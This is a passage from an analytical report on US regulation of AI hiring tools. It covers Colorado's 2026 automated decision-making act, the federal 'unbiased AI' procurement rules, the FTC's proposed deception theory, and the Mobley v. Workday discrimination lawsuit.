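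The number of hiring tools the act covers will depend on the attorney general's rules, which are due by 1 January 2027. A first draft in August offered two competing tests of material influence. Fisher Phillips warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice would determine whether the act covers some of the most common recruiting tools. In an interim draft of 6 October, the attorney general chose one of the tests, Standard 2. That draft presumes material influence if the output concerns the person, was reviewed by the decision-maker and is consistent with the decision. The deployer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

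In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter who read every CV and happened to agree with the software would trigger it. That is true, but only the employer knows how its recruiters reached their decisions. Without a presumption, an employer could approve every ranking automatically and claim that its recruiters had considered each one. At a hearing on 26 October, the privacy group EPIC pressed for stronger rules. No final version was known by early December.

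### Notices, explanations and human review

Only developers that market, configure or license a system for consequential decisions must give deployers documentation on its intended uses, training data and known limitations, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. Under the August draft, a company that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model must, as far as possible, obtain the model developer's documentation and pass it on.

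A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses ADMT in such decisions, but a prominent public notice is enough, such as one on an employer's careers page. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the developer's name and the sources of the personal data.

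The attorney general's draft rules require the deployer to give reasons, which the statute does not expressly do. In its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law rejects vague references to "internal standards" and asks for the principal reasons. The deployer must disclose any score on which the decision rested, and must identify any inference on which it rested and the data behind that inference. In one example, an employer rejected a job applicant because software had inferred her socioeconomic status from her work history and location. Such a disclosure could be valuable evidence, since work history and location may both correlate with ethnicity.

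After an adverse decision, people can also have factual errors in their data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can ask for human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, access to the main evidence and the authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply default to the software's output. An employer with thousands of rejected applicants, or one that has already filled the post, may argue that a review is not commercially reasonable.

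### Penalties and the division of fault

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, according to xAI's complaint. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, enough for less than half of one full-time post. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to Crenshaw.

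Victims cannot sue under the new act, but they can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. The act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable in such lawsuits, and that using software does not excuse discrimination. Developers' liability had been uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a proposal Polis released in March would also have made developers liable when deployers used their tools as designed.

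The court divides liability among the companies according to each one's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, advertised or agreed, and the system materially influenced the decision. An employer that ranks CVs with a chatbot whose developer has ruled out its use for hiring will normally bear the liability alone.

Suppose a court finds a software seller 70% responsible for a discriminatory rejection and the employer 30%. The act does not make each company liable for the full compensation, so unless existing law does, the applicant must collect each company's share separately. If the seller is bankrupt, the applicant may lose most of the money. Colorado's rule is fairer to an employer that could not have detected the fault, but it puts more risk on the applicant than the joint liability that Hacker and colleagues propose for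 Europe.

The act also voids contract clauses that shift liability for a company's own discriminatory conduct, though companies may still buy insurance. This can affect sellers of hiring software, which often ask customers to cover any legal claims. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately for this reason.

### A rejected job applicant under both acts

Suppose a woman from an ethnic minority applies for an accounting job at a Denver firm with 200 employees. The firm uses a CV ranker built on a language model. The ranker places her 140th of 200 applicants, partly because it gives too little weight to degrees from the country where she studied. The recruiter interviews people from the top 20 and rejects everyone else.

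| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Before she applies | Seller and firm must take reasonable care against discrimination, and the firm must assess the risk every year | Seller must supply documentation, but neither has to check for discrimination |
| When she applies | Notice that the firm uses AI | Notice that the firm uses ADMT, possibly just a public one |
| After the rejection | The principal reasons, and how the AI contributed | The software's role, within 30 days; draft rules add the reasons and any score behind them |
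| If her data is wrong | She can have it corrected | She can have it corrected, but cannot have the score changed |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained reviewer who can overturn the decision |
| If the firm discovers discrimination | It must tell the attorney general within 90 days | It has no duty to report it |
| Her own lawsuit | Only under other laws | Only under other laws, but the act confirms that the seller can be liable |

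She mainly loses the requirement that someone look for the problem before it affects her. Under the 2024 act, a competent assessment might have shown that the ranker placed graduates of foreign universities too low, and the firm could have corrected it before she applied. The attorney general could also have demanded to see the assessment. Under the 2026 act, the firm can fully comply while using a ranker that discriminates, as long as it sends the right notices and offers a review.

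The new act gives her information that will mostly help her after the decision. She can learn who built the ranker and, if the draft rules are adopted, her score and the main reasons for it. A reason such as "place of education" would give a lawyer something to investigate. But, as with the EU's right to an explanation, she would not learn how the ranker treated other applicants unless she sued. If she had applied to a firm of 20 people, the new act would compare somewhat better with the old one, which exempted many small firms from the assessment.

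The result changes if the firm asks the software to summarise each CV instead of ranking them. The 2024 act would have covered summaries that the recruiter used as a basis for the decision. The 2026 act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, translate or draft text for human review. The applicant would therefore receive no explanation and have no right to a human review, even if the summaries described her qualifications less favourably than those of equally good applicants. The same exclusion would probably apply to a professor who uses a chatbot to draft a reference letter, even if the chatbot produces a weaker letter for a woman.

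## US federal rules on "unbiased" and "truthful" model outputs

The Trump administration's AI policy treats an output as biased if a developer has steered it towards an ideology at the expense of accuracy. This differs from equality law, where a biased output treats or describes a group worse than others. The two ideas can conflict because officials regard some of the steps developers take against discrimination as ideological steering.

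Federal agencies must already apply the administration's idea of "unbiased" and "truthful" outputs when they buy language models. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed applying it to AI products in general, but was not known to have adopted the proposal by early December.

### The two principles of Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. The order blames the developer for putting diversity ahead of accuracy.

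The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy:

- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

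The rule for developers depends on whether a bias is intentional and whether it is concealed. A civil servant can still ask for a one-sided speech, and a developer can give a model an openly stated point of view. Prejudices that a model absorbed from its training data are not intentional if the developer did not mean to include them, although they might still breach the general neutrality requirement.

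Neither principle mentions discrimination or protected characteristics. A false claim about an ethnic group would fail the truth-seeking principle, but a plain insult might contain no factual claim. If a model wrote weaker reference letters for women, the letters would probably pass both principles, since each letter can be accurate and nobody intended the pattern.

### What agencies must ask of vendors

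*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order. Russell Vought issued the memo, usually cited as M-26-04, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending. Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to include contract terms on the two principles in every new request for offers or order for a language model. They should also add such terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

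An agency must request at least four things from the vendor, which may be the developer or a reseller:

- the acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test results
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

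Large developers usually publish most of this already. If an agency wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, it can ask about training methods, content filters and the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and request the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo's example of such a test is a pair of matched prompts on a political topic. Tests for discrimination also use matched prompts but vary sex or ethnicity.

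An agency can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. This could include changes made for the EU AI Act or a US state law. The memo does not forbid such changes, but a developer that made them may have to explain them to its federal customers.

The memo sets no test or pass mark, so an agency can approve a model on paperwork alone. The memo does not bind national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there. Agencies need not apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, but they should check those models against the principles before using them. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration.

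The sanction is loss of the contract. Agencies should make the relevant terms a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. No such termination appears to be publicly known. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has drafted a clause that goes much further than the memo. GSA published the first version in March, in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and issued a revised version on 17 June after heavy criticism from industry. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the revision relaxed many terms but made the one on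 unbiased AI stricter.

| Subject | First draft (March 2026) | Revised draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Ensure that it does |
| Example of a dogma | "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | None, but the draft lists ways of introducing dogma, such as the choice of training data |
| Refusals | The system must not refuse a request because of the company's discretionary policies | No such rule |
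| Government tests | At any time, with methods that GSA may keep secret | Same, but GSA must reveal the methods if it penalises a contractor for bias |
| Costs after termination for bias | The contractor pays reasonable costs of removing the system | Same, up to a cap set in advance |

The ban on refusals could have directly affected discriminatory text. Many developers have policies against writing hateful material, and a chatbot that followed one might have put the contractor in breach. The first draft did not require retraining the model, so contractors would probably have switched off filters to comply. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, confirms that GSA has dropped the ban.

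Naming diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma would also have made it hard for vendors to know whether training a model to stop producing racist stereotypes was permitted quality control or forbidden ideology. The revised draft removes the example but leaves unclear whether such training is permitted.

If the new duty to "ensure" truthfulness is read literally, no contractor can meet it, because every language model makes mistakes. But a contractor would receive written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A contractor that fails a test it has never seen may still find it hard to know what to correct.

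The contractor would also need the model's developer to confirm compliance in writing. PSC, an association of government contractors, called these obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download (PSC, 2026). Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model.

The clause was still a draft when comments closed on 3 August. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether the agency would make a formal rule or use a "deviation", a quicker way to change contract terms. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) noted that GSA's advance notice of its next bulk contract update did not list the clause, but Pullin and colleagues still expected the update to include it. No final version was known by early December.

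### Executive Order 14365 and the campaign against state AI laws

A purchasing rule binds only companies that want federal business, and it leaves state laws in place. The administration has tried to remove those laws by other means. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes two attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation from a bill, and an attempt to put the ban into a defence bill also failed.

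Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so the order sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and it calls for a recommendation that Congress pass a law overriding such state laws more broadly. Congress was not known to have passed one by early December 2026.

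The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC missed that deadline by almost four months, and in the meantime Colorado replaced the law the order had singled out.

### The FTC's deception theory

On 1 July 2026 the FTC's two commissioners voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out how the FTC applies this test:

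1. AI companies have told consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to produce what the user asks for as faithfully and accurately as the technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect truthful answers that no hidden ideological aim has distorted.
3. A company that trains its model to pursue an aim that users neither requested nor expect, and does not disclose it, misleads them.

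The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". According to the law firm Spencer Fane, other examples include building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the proposal could affect companies that train chatbots not to discriminate against particular groups.

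Under this theory, honest errors are not deceptive, so a hallucination (a false statement that a model produces because of its technical limits) does not by itself breach Section 5. A company could still break the law by misleading customers about how often its model hallucinates.

A company can steer its model toward any aim it likes if consumers know it is doing so, but the FTC does not think a sentence in the terms of service is enough disclosure. The notice must be prominent enough to change what people expect, and later advertising must not undo its effect. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to check whether their disclosures explain when a system puts other objectives ahead of accuracy.

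There is a good case for the basic idea, because users cannot inspect a model's training and a slanted answer may look just like an impartial one. A person who asks a chatbot about history or medicine has reason to care whether its developer has secretly altered the facts. Critics accept part of this. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models and that the law can hold companies to those statements. Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and cited earlier FTC cases over false claims about AI, including one against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias.

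Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, points out that under this theory Section 5 would apply to companies' claims about their models, not to the models' output. A developer could therefore sell a chatbot with progressive or conservative views as long as it did not claim or imply that the chatbot was neutral. The FTC's examples mostly concern progressive views.

The FTC took comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until 31 July. The Federal Register entry still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August. No enforcement case based on the statement's theory appears to be publicly known.

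### Does Section 5 override state law?

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, or by regulating a field so completely that it leaves no room for state law. The FTC Act does neither, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains, and every state has its own consumer protection law. The FTC therefore has to show that a state law conflicts with federal law.

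The proposed statement argues that the federal law against deceiving consumers overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive them, so a company cannot defend a deceptive practice by saying that a state required it. In its press release, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". The proposed statement also objects to Colorado's replacement law because developers may be liable when customers use their products to discriminate.

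The first half of the argument is sound, but it is hard to find a state law that fits it. One kind of conflict arises when a company cannot obey both state and federal law. According to the FTC itself, a company that changes its model to satisfy a state can avoid deception by telling customers about the change. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that generally favours light regulation, agrees that companies can usually comply with both state AI laws and the FTC Act. Colorado's 2026 act does not require anyone to change an output.

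The other kind of conflict arises when a state law obstructs the purposes of a federal one. The FTC could argue that liability for discrimination pushes developers to make adjustments they cannot easily explain to consumers. Moriarty replies that courts have narrowed this form of preemption considerably, and that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Congress is also very unlikely to have intended Section 5 to prohibit developers from reducing unjustified disparities, since its own employment law encourages employers to reduce them, although Executive Order 14281 has told agencies to give disparate impact low priority.

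A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding kind of guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). It explains how the FTC interprets the law, but courts do not have to agree. Publishing it would not by itself invalidate any state law, and EPIC also denies, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), that the FTC has the power to preempt these laws. A cautious company might still change its behaviour to avoid an investigation.

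### Objections to the deception theory

The FTC also has to prove that a company made the promise it is accused of breaking. This is easy if the company advertised its chatbot as politically neutral, but harder if the promise is only implied by the sale of a general-purpose assistant. Sayyed regards many marketing slogans as puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to take literally. The International Center for Law & Economics examined major AI developers' statements and concluded that the FTC may have no workable basis for a case.

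Moriarty also cites an FTC precedent, *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel. The agency's staff argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to call silence about a danger deceptive, because that would expand deception "virtually without limits". If selling a chatbot implies that it has no ideology, it might equally imply that the chatbot keeps data secure or never favours advertisers. Some consumer advocates would welcome that, but it would be an odd result for an administration that wants less AI regulation.

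Ferguson has opposed broad uses of the agency's powers over AI. Two years earlier he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and warned against penalising a developer for what others might do with a general tool (Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). The proposed statement concerns what a company tells its own customers, so it does not strictly contradict his dissent.

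The free speech objection is that choosing how a model answers is an editorial decision protected by the First Amendment. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said that a government may not interfere with private speech to achieve its preferred balance of views. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, also raised First Amendment concerns. The FTC can answer that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims. This answer is strong if a company has broken a specific promise, but much weaker if officials must first infer the promise and then judge opinions to decide which outputs are ideological. xAI's argument against Colorado, that a chatbot's answers are its developer's own speech, would also help a developer that the FTC accused of steering its model's answers.

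Critics also dispute what "accurate" means. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) and the joint comment by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object that there is no unaltered version of a chatbot to compare the steered one with. In its first stage of training, a language model only learns to continue text, including lies and insults. The developer then makes it a useful assistant by training it to prefer some answers over others, for reasons that include politeness and safety as well as truth. The FTC could reply that it only needs to compare what the company built with what it promised. That comparison works when anyone can check the answer, as with the race of the Founding Fathers, but not for a question such as why women earn less than men, where experts disagree about how much weight to give each cause.

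### A CV ranker corrected for a disparity

The theory is easiest to judge when a system's outputs can be measured. Suppose a company sells a CV ranker and promises that it will find "the most qualified candidates". The company tests it on 500 men and 500 women whom experienced recruiters have judged equally qualified. The ranker places 150 men but only 100 women in the top quarter. The company discovers that the ranker lowers people's scores for career breaks, which more of the women have had, although breaks do not predict job performance.

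The company could make the ranker ignore career breaks. If the top quarter then contained 128 men and 122 women, the correction would have reduced the disparity and improved the ranking. An employer that asked for the most qualified candidates would get a list closer to what it requested, so nobody would be deceived, even if the company never mentioned the change. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of treating every attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy. The legal test does not require that reading, but the FTC's reference to "equity" goals encourages it.

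Alternatively, the company could secretly add points to every woman's score until the top quarter contained 125 men and 125 women. The totals would look right, but women without career breaks would rank too high, and some women with long breaks would still rank too low. The FTC's theory fits this case fairly well, because the employer would believe the scores reflected qualifications alone. Disclosing the adjustment would remove the deception, but the practice would probably still violate the federal ban on adjusting employment test scores by sex.

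Real cases are usually less clear, because nobody has a reliable list of equally qualified applicants. Developers often train a ranker on an employer's past decisions and call it accurate if it predicts them. Suppose the original ranker agreed with past recruiters 84% of the time and the corrected one 81%. If those recruiters underrated women, the corrected ranker may be better despite its lower score. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports the FTC's concern that avoiding uneven results across groups can distort accurate outputs, but that concern applies only if the uneven results were accurate.

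The company's safest course is to tell employers what it measured, what it changed and how that affected the results. Most employers would probably welcome this, since a ranker that discriminates could get them sued. Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether a general statement that outputs comply with discrimination law would be enough.

The theory gives the company less reason to look for the fault. If it never tests the ranker, the bias is unintended and resembles an honest error, which the FTC would not treat as deceptive by itself. If it finds the bias and corrects it without telling customers, it risks an accusation of hidden steering. If it finds the bias, leaves it in place and keeps advertising "the most qualified candidates", it is knowingly making a false claim about its product, which Section 5 already forbids.

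## Mobley v. Workday and US civil rights law

US employment law lets a rejected applicant challenge a hiring tool without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The main statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects disabled people, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 and over. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces all three, and workers can also sue.

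*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco, is the main test so far of whether US civil rights laws apply to companies that supply hiring software. It began in February 2023 and had not reached trial by early December 2026. The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, a doctrine that federal agencies have stopped enforcing.

### How a disparate-impact claim proceeds

The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress later wrote it into Title VII, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. A claim has four steps:

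1. The applicant shows a significant disparity between groups, for example in how often they get interviews.
2. She identifies the specific practice at issue and shows that it caused the disparity.
3. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
4. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refused an alternative that would serve its needs equally well with less disparity.

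The CV ranker that penalised career breaks put 150 of 500 men in its top quarter, but only 100 of 500 equally qualified women. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials. A rejected woman would identify the penalty for career breaks as the practice she was challenging, and the employer would have to show that breaks predict poor performance. Even if breaks did predict it to some extent, she could propose a ranker that ignored them and chose equally good staff.

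Statistical evidence of a disparity is weaker when there are fewer applicants. If an employer had only 50 male and 50 female applicants and the same selection rates, chance would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. A single applicant to a small firm can therefore rarely prove a disparity. This gives applicants a reason to sue together and to sue the vendor, whose software has processed applications for many firms.

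Title VII relaxes the second step if nobody can separate the elements of a decision process for analysis, and allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice. This could help someone rejected by a language model, since even its developer may be unable to say which words in a CV lowered the score.

The third step constrains employers in practice. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a 2021 case in which the EEOC won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. Many of the women had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test measured anything the job required. Age claims are harder to win because the employer only has to show that its practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and the fourth step does not apply.

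### The vendor as the employer's agent

Workday sells software that companies use to advertise jobs, collect applications and manage staff. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him, some within hours. He argues that his CV could have signalled his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday disputes this.

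The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024. At that rate, 100 applications would bring seven or eight offers. Mobley's record is therefore unusual, but it is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. Some jobs attract far more applicants than others, and Workday says the plaintiffs did not meet the minimum requirements for every job.

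Mobley sued only Workday, which did not employ him or decide whom its customers hired. His lawyers argued that Title VII still covered Workday, either as an "employment agency" or as an employer's "agent", which the law counts as an employer. Judge Rita Lin rejected the first argument because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates for employers. She accepted the second in July 2024 because customers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those based on disparate impact, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

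Under Lin's ruling, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be an employer's agent if the employer used it to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones. A vendor becomes an agent only if its software takes part in the decision, for example by recommending some applicants over others, instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria.

The agency theory puts responsibility on the company best placed to find a fault affecting thousands of employers, though applicants can still sue the employers too. But Lin has so far ruled only that the theory is plausible if the allegations are true. The plaintiffs must still prove that Workday's customers delegated these decisions to it.

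### What the three features produce

The case now concerns three features. One, Candidate Skills Match, belongs to Workday's own recruiting product. The other two came with HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

| Feature | What it does | What the recruiter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Extracts skills from a job posting and from an application, then compares them | A label: "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score" |
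| Spotlight | Measures how well an application matches a vacancy | A measure of the match |
| Fetch | Searches past applicants for people who might suit a vacancy | Suggested candidates |

As described in the litigation, all three analyse text and return labels, matches or names. None writes text about applicants, so the case bears directly on the ranking of CVs and only indirectly on a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each candidate. Title VII does not distinguish between the two, because it regulates employment practices whatever form they take.

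An earlier version of the dispute also covered the Workday Assessment Connector. The plaintiffs alleged that it learned which candidates an employer disfavoured and then recommended fewer people like them. Workday replied that the connector only provided a link to other companies' AI.

### The age collective of May 2025

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, a lawsuit that covers only people who choose to join it. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Three conditions define that phrase:

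- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

A "low" label from Candidate Skills Match could qualify. Lin did not decide whether a "good" or "fair" label would, and told the parties to negotiate the cutoff.

Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, that each customer decides whether to turn on the AI, and that the applicants differ too much to sue together. Lin replied that the central question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, has the same answer for everyone in the group. She added that applicants who want a court to stop the practice need only show that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again, not that they would have got the job. Their qualifications may matter if they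 want compensation.

Workday also objected to the group's size, noting that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period. Lin rejected the objection, writing that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

At this stage the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations that they had a common complaint, so the ruling was not a finding of discrimination. Its immediate effect was to let other applicants learn of the lawsuit and join, and more than 15,000 have done so.

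In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the ADEA does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, in Chicago and Atlanta, have ruled against applicants on the same question. Their decisions do not bind a court in California, but they make Workday's argument more serious than Bussing suggests in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Bussing considers it weak because applicants have brought such claims for years. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the age claim could still fail years from now.

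### The June 2026 ruling on California law

The plaintiffs added sex discrimination and several claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act in late 2025. Workday replied that the state's law could not cover applicants who live elsewhere and apply for jobs elsewhere. At a hearing, Lin called this argument "odd" because it seemed to subject Workday instead to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world (Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

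On 22 June 2026 the judge let the California claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood set out her reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters and screens applications from there. If so, the conduct takes place in California, wherever the applicant lives.

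Lin also held that Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers are liable. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring. A plaintiff can therefore sue the vendor without first proving a case against each employer.

The ruling could also affect other companies with headquarters in California, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A rejected applicant in Texas might sue one of them under California law if the company supplied a hiring tool and ran it from California. California's civil rights regulator has also issued detailed rules on automated hiring systems.

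Judge Lin also kept a disability claim. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring software can infer illness from indirect signs, such as medical leave, and screen people out on that basis. In March, Lin had found too little to connect the software with the plaintiff's actual health conditions. The June ruling settled only that the new allegations were within the permitted amendments, so Hughes still has to show that Workday's tools make such inferences. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

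### Workday's filings of November 2026

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class action normally includes everyone who fits its definition, whether or not they have signed up. On 10 November Workday filed an opposition to that request and a motion to break up the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

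- Workday is a software vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge whether Workday acted as an agent only job by job.
- The classes would take in millions of people who applied for thousands of vacancies at hundreds of employers over six years.
- Two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Each customer switches them on and configures them.
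- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age collective, there is no evidence that any feature scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. None has shown an injury traceable to Workday.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not.

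Workday also denies that its tools discriminate. It says they look "only at job qualifications", not at race, age or disability, and that it tests them rigorously to ensure they do not harm protected groups (Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

In 2025, Lin treated Workday's "AI recommendation system" as a single policy, but said that Workday could later present evidence that the system did not work in a unified way. If Fetch and Candidate Skills Match use different data and methods, a disparity in one is weak evidence of a disparity in the other. Lin could then narrow the case to one feature instead of ending the group claims.

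The last argument in the list shows that many of the plaintiffs' rejections cannot have involved a challenged feature, because fewer than one in five of those employers had enabled one. But it leaves open whether the features make a difference, since most applications fail everywhere and people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections. To find out, an expert would have to compare how often older and younger applicants succeed at employers with and without a feature.

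The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data for such a comparison. In May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. Beeler also refused them Workday's bias-testing data, which attorney-client privilege protected because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues report that the privilege held even though a Workday fact sheet told customers that the company tests for bias.

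Beeler did order Workday to disclose reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since the company uses the same tools to hire. Missing ages are easier to deal with because an expert could estimate them from graduation years, though less reliably for people who studied late. Lin had already suggested in 2025 that graduation years could help to identify members of the age collective.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, but the rulings will not decide whether Workday's software discriminates. If Workday wins, Mobley and the other named plaintiffs can continue their claims, but everyone else will have to sue individually, which few rejected applicants can afford. If Workday loses, it will face far greater pressure to settle.

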